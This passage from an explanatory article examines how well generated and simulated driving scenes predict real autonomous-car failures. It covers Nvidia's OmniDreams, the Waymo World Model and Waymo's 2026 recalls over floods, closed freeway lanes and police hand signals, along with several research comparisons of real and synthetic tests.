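The extra training slowed the decline, but the last five seconds still have an FVD 2.8 times as high as the first five. A hazard that appears after 18 seconds is therefore shown less realistically than one that appears after three. If a planner fails more often late in a test, the lower image quality may be part of the cause. Testers could reduce the problem by placing the hazard early, or measure it by showing the same hazard at different times. Nvidia reports decent quality even after several minutes, but its measurements stop at 20 seconds.

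Reconstructions get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, but not over time. To compare NuRec's reconstructions with OmniDreams, Nvidia saved the paths that planners had driven in each simulator and rendered every path in both. Their FVD was similar close to the recorded path. Further away, NuRec's rose sharply, while OmniDreams' changed much less.

This is OmniDreams' clearest advantage over a reconstruction, although FVD probably overstates it. No real video exists for the new paths, so Nvidia had to compare the images with the original recordings. The view from a car that has mounted the pavement should look quite different from those recordings. A fairer test would check whether lane lines, kerbs and vehicles appear where the map puts them, and whether their placement becomes less accurate with distance.

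OmniDreams also needs much more computing than NuRec, so replacing every reconstruction with it would be expensive. Nvidia has tried combining the two by training another version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec's images. This version starts from the damaged image instead of random noise, which helps it preserve the layout of the real street while removing blur and filling gaps. The repaired streets look cleaner in Nvidia's example pictures, but a planner would still have to drive in them to show whether the repairs change its behaviour.

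## The Waymo World Model and Waymo's 2026 recalls

In February 2026, four months before Nvidia described OmniDreams, Waymo announced a world model that can generate simulated driving scenes with tornadoes, lions and floods. Between April and November, Waymo's cars drove into a real flood and into closed freeway lanes, and one had a collision after following a police officer's hand signals. Waymo issued four recalls over these events. Its filings with the US road safety agency, along with press reports, let readers compare the rare scenes Waymo generates with the situations its cars mishandle.

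### How the model works

Waymo built the Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that generates photorealistic, interactive environments. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos. According to Waymo, most simulators of this kind are trained only on their makers' own road recordings, which are unlikely to include rare sights such as an elephant.

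Waymo's cars also use lidar, which ordinary video doesn't include, so Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar data as well as camera images. The two have to agree, because a car on a real street would not see an elephant 20 metres ahead in its camera images and an open road in its lidar data. Waymo can compare generated lidar with its recordings of ordinary traffic, but it presumably has few recordings of the rarest scenes. Still water, for example, reflects much of a laser beam away from the car, which leaves gaps in the lidar data. A model trained mostly on dry roads might fill those gaps with solid ground.

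Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- Driving actions change what the car sees next, so a planner can drive in the generated world as it can in OmniDreams. An engineer can also replay a recorded drive and find out what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way.
- The scene layout sets the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
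- Written instructions change the weather or the time of day, or describe an entirely new scene.

The model can also convert ordinary video from a phone or dashcam into a scene as a Waymo car would record it. Waymo's examples come from Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park in Utah. Waymo says this method is the most realistic because the scene comes from real footage. But a dashcam normally faces forward, so the model has to generate the side and rear views and all the lidar data.

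A more efficient version of the model runs longer scenes, such as two drivers negotiating a narrow lane. Waymo calls the reduction in computing dramatic but gives no figure.

### The scenes that Waymo showed

Waymo illustrated the announcement with 14 short scenes of rare situations, in three groups:

| Group | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Weather and disasters | The Golden Gate Bridge in light snow; a tornado; a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant flood water, with floating furniture; a tropical street in snow; a raging fire |
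| Dangerous events | A driver leaving the road; a car ahead driving into tree branches; furniture balanced on a car's roof; a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road |
| Unusual objects | An elephant; a longhorn; a lion; a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex; a tumbleweed the size of a car |

Another clip begins as a replay of a real encounter with a wrong-way driver, then switches to generated images as the Waymo car gets out of the way. Four longer scenes show more ordinary driving, including a car going round a stopped vehicle in fast freeway traffic. No caption mentions roadworks, cones, a closed lane or a police officer.

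Companies choose such examples to impress, so they are a poor guide to what Waymo tests. Waymo claims billions of miles of simulated driving, which very likely include some traffic cones.

The announcement does not report how closely the cars' behaviour in generated scenes matches their behaviour on the road. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. Nvidia at least compared four planners in OmniDreams and in a second simulator.

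### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove on. Waymo gives this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for a recall of 3,791 cars. The Washington Times (2026) adds that the road was in San Antonio, Texas, and the flood swept the car away without injuring anyone.

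Waymo defined the defect as the car's tendency to slow "but not stop" when it detects such water on a faster road. By that definition, the fault is in the car's response rather than its detection, as in most of the DiffusionDrive collisions that Seyam and colleagues examined. Perception may still have contributed, because judging water's depth is harder than detecting it. Waymo left the form's cause field blank.

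Depth matters a great deal. A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. If it weighs 2,200 kilograms and has a flat, watertight underside measuring 4.7 by 1.9 metres, this takes

$$\frac{2{,}200}{1{,}000 \times 4.7 \times 1.9} \approx 0.25 \text{ metres}$$

of water above the underside, and a current can push the car sideways before that. From the driver's position, muddy water of a safe depth can look much the same as water a quarter of a metre deeper.

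Waymo's generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac predates the San Antonio accident by about two months, so the company could already generate floods when one of its cars drove into a real one. But a planner could pass a test in the cul-de-sac and still fail in San Antonio, because the two floods call for different decisions. In the cul-de-sac, floating furniture makes it obvious that the water is deep, and a car there would normally be moving slowly. Braking at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, a car needs 2 metres to stop from 10 miles per hour but 32 metres from 40 miles per hour. On a faster road, stopping for every large puddle would also risk a collision from behind.

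A generated flood is also a poor test of whether water is safe to cross. A prompt for a flooded street may not specify the depth, and the resulting video may not establish one. Unless the tester specifies the depth and makes the video match it, borderline cases have no correct answer. Landmarks such as a half-submerged kerb or parked car would help show the depth, but they would also make the decision easier.

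On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-based rules and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This first remedy did not change how the cars respond to water, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May.

### Freeway construction zones

The June recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo describes two sets of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closure on 18 May and entered freeway lanes with active construction. These add up to 13 entries, but Waymo also mentions "other events" without counting them.

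The cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp-closure signs, which is a failure of perception. Waymo says that in the Bay Area the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning error, in which the car may detect the closure but treat another hazard as more urgent.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a merge. The car may have moved away from the merging traffic and treated the gap between the cones as free space, but this is only a guess because Waymo has not named the other hazards.

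The two faults require different tests. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the recall, also treats missed signs as a perception problem and wrongly ranked hazards as a planning problem. To test whether the car misses signs, a tester needs realistic signs of many kinds, some dirty or partly hidden. The signs can be clear when testing how it ranks hazards, but other traffic must be crowding the car, so a generated scene of a closed lane on an empty freeway would not reveal this fault.

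Sometimes the car should enter the closed lane. If a lorry is about to hit it from the side and the closed lane is empty, a good driver goes through the cones. Giving construction zones a higher priority must not make the car accept a worse collision to avoid them. The DoNews commentary describes research on this kind of side effect by Feng Shuo of Tsinghua University and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They call it a seesaw when training makes a system safer in some scenarios but less safe in others. Testers would therefore need scenes where the car should enter the closed lane as well as scenes where it should not.

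Waymo's software update was meant to improve the car's recognition and priorities. It also made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone and respond better to emergency vehicles there. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an incident relevant to the last change. In May, a Waymo car carrying a San Francisco couple accelerated through a construction zone while police chased it. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to give its remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

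### Closed lanes again, and police hand signals

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars again entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software so that the cars would encounter such lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes that were coned off for construction.

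These are probably the same three cars that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reported in a closure on Highway 101. Paoletto (2026) writes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November because of this incident and another on Highway 280. In the second, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that in a traffic break, a police car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that a crew can clear debris ahead. Drivers are supposed to stay behind the police car, and although there is no sign or road marking for this, most people work it out from the situation.

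Waymo then suspended its freeway rides nationwide. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted them in California. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars.

For the closed lanes, the stated fault is "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" them. Wilkins attributes this wording to the DMV but links it to Waymo's recall filing. It covers both perception and response, but how much each contributed is unclear. The remedy is to keep the cars off freeways until Waymo finds a permanent fix.

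The other recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was directing traffic by hand, and then something briefly obstructed the officer. The published accounts describe the fault as a poor response to manual commands and don't say whether it lay in perception or planning. If the obstruction hid the officer from the car, the car had to remember the instruction and keep following it. A photograph of an officer with a raised hand could test whether a model recognises the signal, but not whether the car would still obey after a bus had passed between them. Waymo had updated the whole fleet by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

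| Recall | Cars | Reported events | Stated fault | Remedy at the latest filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (May) | 3,791 | 1 | Car detects water but does not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; permanent fix in development |
| Freeway construction zones (June) | 3,871 | 13 | Car misses the closure, or gives other hazards priority | Software update and operational changes |
| Closed freeway lanes (November) | 4,488 | 11 | Car fails to recognise and avoid closed lanes properly | No freeway driving; permanent fix in development |
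| Manual traffic control (November) | 4,488 | 1 collision | Car responds poorly to hand signals | Software update |

A similar problem had already recurred with school buses. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they had passed stopped buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the software fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

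Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes after the June update, so 13 known failures and a dedicated repair were not enough to prepare them for the variety of closed lanes they later met. The update may have prevented many entries for each one that occurred, but the number of closures the cars passed correctly is unknown.

The failures also came in clusters. Of the 24 entries into construction zones and closed lanes, 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. All the cars run similar software, so if one mishandles a layout, the next one to arrive probably will too. This makes the usual road-testing statistics less reliable, because they treat each mile as an independent trial. A fleet can drive millions of miles without trouble and then fail several times in one evening because a road crew has arranged its cones in an unfamiliar way.

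### Whether the simulations failed

The recalls do not prove that Waymo's simulations failed, because Waymo has not said which of these situations it had simulated or how its cars performed in them. Waymo may never have simulated a flood on a fast road, or it may have simulated one that was easier than the real flood. The cars may also have failed the test, and Waymo may have judged the risk acceptable. All three would lead to the same recall, but only an overly easy scene would mean the simulated scenes were at fault. A failure that Waymo found in simulation and fixed before release would never appear in a recall filing, so the recalls also don't show how often simulation succeeded.

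El Español's figure of 50 million miles a quarter implies that Waymo's cars drove about 22 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. They entered closed lanes 11 times in that period, or about once every 2 million miles on all types of road. A billion simulated miles would include roughly 500 such entries if the simulation had the same mix of roads and closures and the simulated cars behaved like the real ones.

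Waymo claims billions of simulated miles, which should have given it many chances to find this fault unless those miles differ from real ones in important ways. They may well differ, because developers usually simulate selected situations rather than random stretches of road, and many of the miles were driven by older software. The total distance therefore means little without a breakdown by situation.

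The DoNews commentary argues that the June recall shouldn't count as a defect in world models themselves. Construction zones and standing water are familiar, and the writer assumes that Waymo's training covered them. But a system that handles each of these well can still fail when they combine on a real road with a particular speed, traffic flow and set of temporary signs. This explanation fits the Bay Area events, if the cars did prioritize another hazard over the closure. It fits Phoenix less well, because the cars there missed the signs altogether.

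### Which rare scenes are worth simulating

How many crashes a hazard causes depends on how often cars meet it and how often they then mishandle it. Suppose a car meets a tornado once in a billion miles and always mishandles it, but mistakenly enters a closed lane once every 2 million miles. Closed lanes would then cause 500 times as many failures as tornadoes. Each mishandled tornado would have to do far more harm than a mistaken lane entry to deserve the same attention.

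Few cities have elephants on the road, but an elephant can still be a useful test because it is a large solid object that probably fits none of the planner's usual categories. If the car stops for it, that is some evidence that the car would stop for other unfamiliar obstacles. However, the models tested in Fail2Drive reacted better to some unfamiliar animals than to others, which suggests that a tester would learn more from many different objects than from one elephant.

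Familiar situations are hard to test because their features can combine in so many ways. Suppose five features of a freeway closure matter: the spacing of the cones, the type of sign, the light, the speed of traffic and the behaviour of the nearest car. If each has four possible values, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ different closures. Software testers often test just enough cases to cover every pair of values, which here takes 16 scenes. At least one of them would have both wide gaps between cones and a car merging from the side. But the 16 scenes would cover only 16 of the 64 combinations of any three features, so they might miss a failure that occurs only with wide gaps, a merging car and darkness.

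Real failures can help testers choose among the combinations. The DoNews commentary proposes rebuilding each failure as a set of scenes that vary the speeds, the cone positions and the behaviour of nearby cars. The repaired system would then drive through all of them, and through other scenes to check that it had not become too cautious. World Engine already does something similar with difficult moments from recordings, and the Waymo World Model's layout control looks well suited to this approach. After the Phoenix events, for example, an engineer could have kept the freeway and moved the closure from the ramp to the next lane, which is close to what the cars in the Bay Area encountered a month later. It is not known whether Waymo did this.

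Building a test from a failure requires a car to fail on a public road first. Testers can reduce this risk by starting from less serious events, such as a car that hesitated at a closure or called its remote staff for help. They can also use other people's footage. If a driver films a traffic break in a city that Waymo doesn't yet serve, dashcam conversion might turn the video into a test before Waymo's cars arrive.

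### Waymo's reply and its safety record

Waymo describes the recalls as routine improvements. In June it told Reuters that it had "identified an area of improvement" around freeway construction zones and had voluntarily restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). In November it called the two new recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands to more complex driving environments. A voluntary recall does not mean that the cars are taken off the road, and ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) corrected a report that the June recall would do so.

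Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers notes. The recalls don't contradict this figure. The flood injured nobody, and Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn. Of the events that led directly to the November recalls, only the one with the police officer involved a collision.

But crash statistics don't count a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. The DMV based its ban on the danger to workers, vehicles and equipment in those zones, and 11 entries are too few to measure that danger. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 11 entries, assuming they were independent. Three of them happened on the same day, so the true uncertainty is larger.

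## Testing the same system in real and synthetic scenes

Nvidia compared OmniDreams with another simulator, not real roads, and Waymo's announcement included no comparison for its world model. A few research groups have tested the same system in both real and synthetic scenes, using either a model car or photographs of real obstacles.

### Four possible outcomes

If the driving system passes in both the real and synthetic scenes, or fails in both, the synthetic result is correct. If it fails only in the synthetic scene, the result is a false alarm, and engineers may spend weeks on a fault that exists only in the simulator. If it fails only in the real scene, the synthetic test has missed a failure, which is usually worse because the fault can end up in cars on the road.

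In the invented example below, a car drives through ten scenes on a real road and in two simulators.

| Scenes | Real road | Simulator A | Outcome for A | Simulator B | Outcome for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | Fail | Fails in both | Fail | Fails in both |
| 2–3 | Fail | Fail | Fails in both | Pass | Missed failure |
| 4 | Fail | Pass | Missed failure | Pass | Missed failure |
| 5 | Pass | Fail | False alarm | Fail | False alarm |
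| 6–7 | Pass | Pass | Passes in both | Fail | False alarm |
| 8–10 | Pass | Pass | Passes in both | Pass | Passes in both |
| Pass rate | 60% | 60% | | 60% | |

All three pass rates are 60%, but simulator A matches the real result in eight scenes and simulator B in only four. B predicts one of the four real failures. Picking four scenes at random would find 1.6 of them on average, so B is worse than guessing. Its pass rate still matches the real one because it has as many false alarms as missed failures.

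A simulator's overall accuracy can also mislead. If a car fails in one real scene out of 100, a simulator in which every car always passes is right 99 times but misses the only failure. Testers therefore need to measure missed failures and false alarms separately. Simulator A misses 25% of the real failures and raises a false alarm in 17% of the scenes that the real car passes. Simulator B misses 75% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 50% of the passes.

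### A model car in four kinds of test

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares real and synthetic tests of a Donkey Car, a small self-driving car with an open-source design. The car has a camera and a lidar-like depth sensor with a range of 5 metres. The team built a digital copy of the car and its indoor tracks, using photographs of the real floors. Infrared cameras around the track measured the real car's position to within a millimetre.

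The car drove with two systems. The end-to-end system is DAVE-2, the Nvidia network from 2016, which the team trained on camera images from 50 laps of the first track. The modular system uses the depth sensor instead of the camera. It groups the sensor's readings into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it.

The team compared real runs with three kinds of test:

| Test | Car's motion | What the driving system receives |
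|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated sensor data |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated sensor data |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real sensor data with simulated obstacles added |
| Real run | Real | Real sensor data |

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moves around the real track while its driving system receives the simulator's view from the same position. In mixed reality, software draws the simulated obstacles onto the live camera image. For the depth sensor, it compares the real and simulated distances at each pixel and keeps the shorter one. Mixed reality resembles ExceptionDrive's edited photographs, except that the picture changes as the car moves.

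The tests used three scenarios. The easy one had two obstacles on straight stretches, just after bends. The hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another immediately after it. The third took place in a different room, with a cluttered background, thinner lane markings and no centre line. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

The team also measured how far each path strayed from the real one, using the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, with neither turning back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both reach the end:

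$$F(A,B)=\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \max_{t}\ \lVert A(\alpha(t))-B(\beta(t))\rVert,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly each of them moves along paths $A$ and $B$.

The table gives the number of failed runs, with the Fréchet distance from the real path in brackets.

| System and scenario | Real | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.53 m) | 0 of 5 (0.43 m) | 0 of 5 (0.27 m) |
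| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (3.25 m) | 5 of 5 (3.55 m) | 0 of 5 (0.30 m) |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (3.73 m) | Not tested | 3 of 3 (0.40 m) |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.31 m) | 0 of 5 (0.32 m) | 0 of 5 (0.19 m) |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 (1.37 m) | 2 of 8 (1.49 m) | 4 of 8 (0.84 m) |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 (0.37 m) | Not tested | 0 of 3 (0.15 m) |

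Mixed reality came closest to the real runs in every row, and its failure counts matched exactly. The simulation missed all seven real failures, and its own five failures all occurred where the real car always passed. Its overall pass rate was still reasonably close to the real car's, at 83% compared with 76%.

### Why the verdicts differed

In the hard scenario, the end-to-end system failed every vehicle-in-the-loop run, in which the car's motion was real but the images were simulated. It passed every mixed-reality run, which combined real images with simulated obstacles. The simulated images must therefore have caused the false alarms. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, the simulated images scored 0.21 against matching real images, and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The network had trained only on real images, so the simulated ones were out of distribution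 for it.

The end-to-end system passed in simulation, but in the new room, where the background was unfamiliar, the real car left the track every time. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulated car passed because the simulator didn't reproduce the change of surroundings.

The modular system's failures in the hard scenario also came from perception. When the team gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car went from four failures in eight runs to none. The simulated depth sensor was too accurate to reveal the problem. Using exact positions also reduced the distance between the simulated and real paths from 1.37 metres to 0.25.

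The simulator therefore overstated one driving system's failures and understated the other's in the same scenario. A developer couldn't correct this by subtracting a fixed number of failures from every simulated result, because the error depends on which sensors a system uses and how it uses them.

Matching failure counts would not be enough either, because failures can happen in different places. The modular system's two vehicle-in-the-loop failures were not where the real ones occurred, and they included a collision with the other obstacle. In mixed reality, the collisions happened at the same spot as in the real runs, and the lane departures happened slightly away from the real ones.

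These results rest on few runs. If the simulated and real runs had the same chance of failure, the probability of a five-to-none split in failures in the observed direction, with five runs each, would be 1 in 252. The probability would be 1 in 26 for the modular system's four-to-none split in eight runs each, and 1 in 20 for the new room's three-to-none split. The close match in mixed reality is less certain than it looks, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

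In mixed reality, the simulated obstacles lined up well with real ones near the centre of the picture, but less well towards the edges. With two obstacles side by side, the overlap between the simulated and real outlines (where 1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.75 at 40 centimetres to 0.29 at 160 centimetres. The method also needs a real car in a real place, so it is better suited to testing objects, such as a ladder on the road, than weather, such as a snowstorm.

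### What a model car can and cannot show

The Donkey Car experiment shows that a synthetic test can miss real failures and can also report failures that would not happen in the real world. It also separates the effect of the images from the effect of the car's motion. Repeating the hard scenario with a full-size car would be expensive, and every collision would cause damage.

The experiment can't show how large the reality gap is for road vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a model car doesn't reproduce a full-size car's suspension or weight distribution, that their tracks are simple, and that their simulator isn't fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size cars, but to a different degree.

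Speed is another important difference. In the team's motion tests, the car averaged about 0.6 metres per second, and its right turns had a radius of 1.14 metres. The sideways acceleration at that speed is

$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{0.61^2}{1.14} \approx 0.3 \text{ metres per second squared},$$

whereas a road car can brake at about 8 metres per second squared before its tyres lose grip. The model car never comes close to skidding, so its tests would not expose a simulator that handles skids badly. The team concludes that errors in perception matter more than errors in motion, but this may not hold for an emergency swerve at motorway speed.

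### Pasted objects and real obstacles

Perception researchers can make the comparison more easily, because they need only photographs. Many driving systems contain a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The network may assign one of these classes with high confidence to an object that belongs to none of them. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) show a network labelling a tiger as a person. They tested methods that score how unfamiliar each pixel looks, so that the car can at least detect that something is wrong.

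One test set, Static, contains street photographs with animals, furniture and other objects pasted in. Another uses real photographs from Lost and Found, a collection for which researchers placed small obstacles on real roads. The table gives average precision, which is high if the pixels with the highest scores belong to unknown objects.

| Method | What counts as a sign of an unknown object | Pasted objects | Real obstacles |
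|---|---|---|---|
| Learned density | The network's internal features were rare in training | 62.1 | 4.3 |
| Bayesian | Repeated runs disagree when random parts of the network are off | 48.7 | 9.8 |
| Extra class | The pixel resembles regions outside the normal classes | 45.0 | 10.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | The features are far from those of training images | 44.0 | 3.5 |
| Dirichlet | A network trained to be unsure about unknown objects is unsure | 31.3 | 34.3 |
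| Softmax entropy | An ordinary network is unsure which class to choose | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| Random guessing | None | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Scores for real obstacles are lower partly because the obstacles are small. They cover only 0.3% of the pixels, so random guessing scores 0.3. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the size of the drop.

The variants rank in only partly the same order on pasted and real objects. The full results cover 11 variants, and 39 of the 55 pairs (71%) have the same order on both. But the variant that scores best on pasted objects, which a developer relying on that test would choose, comes fifth on real obstacles and is almost useless there. Dirichlet, the best variant on real obstacles, comes seventh on pasted objects.

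The quality of the pasting seems to matter. Blum and colleagues also made a test set with objects from the web, and in June 2019 they added blur and glare to make the objects blend in better. Learned density's score fell from 78.9 on the March version to 41.9 on the June version, while Dirichlet's rose from 27.7 to 43.6. In the March version, 37 of the 55 pairs of methods had the same order as on real obstacles, compared with 45 in the June version. Some methods may have been reacting to signs of editing rather than to the objects. But the June version also contained new objects, so the better blending may not explain the whole change.

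### Rankings also change between real datasets

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) argue in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that synthetic images of this kind are unrealistic and don't represent what a car may meet. Their benchmark contains only real photographs, in two sets. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 pictures from the web with unknown objects anywhere in the scene, and RoadObstacle21 has 327 pictures of obstacles on the road.

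Their results serve as a control for Fishyscapes by showing how much rankings change between real datasets. They tested ten methods on both their datasets and on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found. Of the 45 pairs of methods, 33 (73%) rank in the same order on RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, but only 28 (62%) do on RoadAnomaly21 and Lost and Found. One method, which uses learned density, scores 37.5 on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.8 on RoadObstacle21.

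Switching from pasted to real objects in Fishyscapes thus changed the methods' ranking about as much as switching from one real dataset to another. The comparison is rough because the two studies didn't test the same methods. Still, the change in ranking alone doesn't prove that pasting was the cause. Blum and colleagues note that the Lost and Found pictures show car parks, industrial areas and small residential streets, which look different from the city streets in the network's training data.

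### Obstacles made with diffusion models

Diffusion models can blend an object into a scene better than pasting can, but they don't necessarily make the scores more reliable. In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated whole street scenes in different weather, then used a diffusion model to insert obstacles such as dogs and sofas. They tested four newer detectors on 1,200 of these pictures and on several real datasets. The table gives the average precision of each detector as its developers released it.

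| Detector | Generated scenes | Lost and Found (real) | RoadAnomaly21 (real) | RoadObstacle21 (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 80.5 | 74.5 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
| RPL | 77.3 | 70.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 59.0 | 69.5 | 95.5 | 92.8 |
| RbA | 51.0 | 78.3 | 89.4 | 98.4 |

RbA is last by a wide margin on the generated scenes but first on two of the three real sets. One of these is RoadObstacle21, where the best detector on the generated scenes comes last. RbA also does badly on generated city streets in clear weather (50.0, compared with 74.8 for UNO), so unusual weather can't be the main reason for its poor results on generated scenes. It may be reacting to the generated street as well as to the obstacle.

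A larger experiment gives a more favourable result for synthetic images. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from European cities. They used a diffusion model to generate streets at night and in rain, snow and fog, then compared each network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on real ones. The correlation was 0.86 for rain, 0.85 for night and snow, and 0.77 for fog, where 1 would be a perfect match. For night scenes, the correlation with real accuracy was more than twice as high for the generated images as for ordinary Cityscapes photographs. The networks' ability to detect unknown objects inserted into images also correlated strongly with their ability to detect real ones.

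The two results are compatible. The 40 networks include old and new designs of very different quality, so a test that separates good networks from bad ones will show a high correlation. Ranking four strong detectors is harder, because a small bias in the images can change their order. Neither result shows whether the synthetic and real tests agree on individual scenes, since a network could have the same average accuracy in both but fail on different streets.

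### How often researchers check against reality

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure the reality gap or try to reduce it, found in a search of 4,195 publications. Lambertenghi and Stocco worked on both this review and the Donkey Car experiment.

Of these, 132 (56%) compare simulated results directly with real ones. The next table shows what all 235 studies use as a reference, if they use one:

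| Reference for the comparison | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real scene, sensor data and vehicle control | 55 | 23% |
| Real scene and sensor data, no vehicle control | 49 | 21% |
| No reference | 40 | 17% |
| Entirely simulated | 14 | 6% |
| Other combinations | 77 | 33% |

Of the 55 studies with a fully real reference, 50 include experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware, and five use recordings. Recordings are enough to check whether a simulated camera image resembles a real one, but not to determine how a car would have behaved in closed loop.

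A bigger obstacle to judging synthetic tests is that few studies measure safety outcomes. The most common subject is sensor data or perception, with 107 studies. Only 34 report a safety outcome such as collisions, and only eight of those give a rate of passes and failures or of human takeovers. Most researchers in the field therefore can't tell how many false alarms or missed failures their simulators produce.

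A smaller difference in sensor data or timing between simulated and real tests doesn't guarantee a more reliable verdict. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second has to stop for an obstacle 15 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 14.1 metres, which leaves 0.9 metres, or about 60 milliseconds, for the car to react. If the simulated car reacts in 50 milliseconds and the real one in 100, the simulated car stops in time and the real one hits the obstacle. If the obstacle were 30 metres ahead, both cars would stop in time despite the same difference in timing.

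Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks that pair simulated and real runs, report all four combinations of pass and fail, and separate routine situations from borderline ones. Their count excludes preprints and company reports, so carmakers may have made such comparisons without publishing them in a reviewed journal or conference. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat much of the published work, since 188 of the 235 studies (80%) report no public code, data or other material.

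## When a generated scene counts as safety evidence

Paired real and synthetic runs are hardest to arrange for a world model, because it can generate situations that nobody has recorded. In July 2026, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich proposed a standard of proof for this case in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. It lists what developers should demonstrate about a world model before anyone treats its results for a planner as safety evidence. The researchers offer it as a first proposal for others to refine.

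### Two untested networks

In a hand-built simulator such as CARLA, engineers write the rules for braking and steering and can check each rule against measurements. If the simulated car stops in 14 metres and the real one needs 16, they know the error is 2 metres and can look for its cause in the tyre model. After enough of these checks, they trust the simulator, and only the driving system is still in doubt.

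A world model learns from video what usually happens next, and it has no tyre model to inspect. Like the planner it is used to test, it is a trained network that has not been checked. If the planner crashes in a generated street, the error may be in either network. Oefinger and colleagues call this the "trust inversion".

They also call a world model's reality gap "immeasurable" because no recording exists of the futures it generates, but this is too strong for ordinary driving. A tester can give the model the first second of a recorded drive and the driver's steering, then compare the generated video with the rest of the recording. This comparison works only for what the driver actually did. A reconstructed street is easier to check because testers can compare its appearance with the recording it came from.

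### The action-coverage gap

A driving world model estimates the probability of the next images $o'$, given the current images $o$ and an action $a$:

$$p(o' \mid o, a).$$

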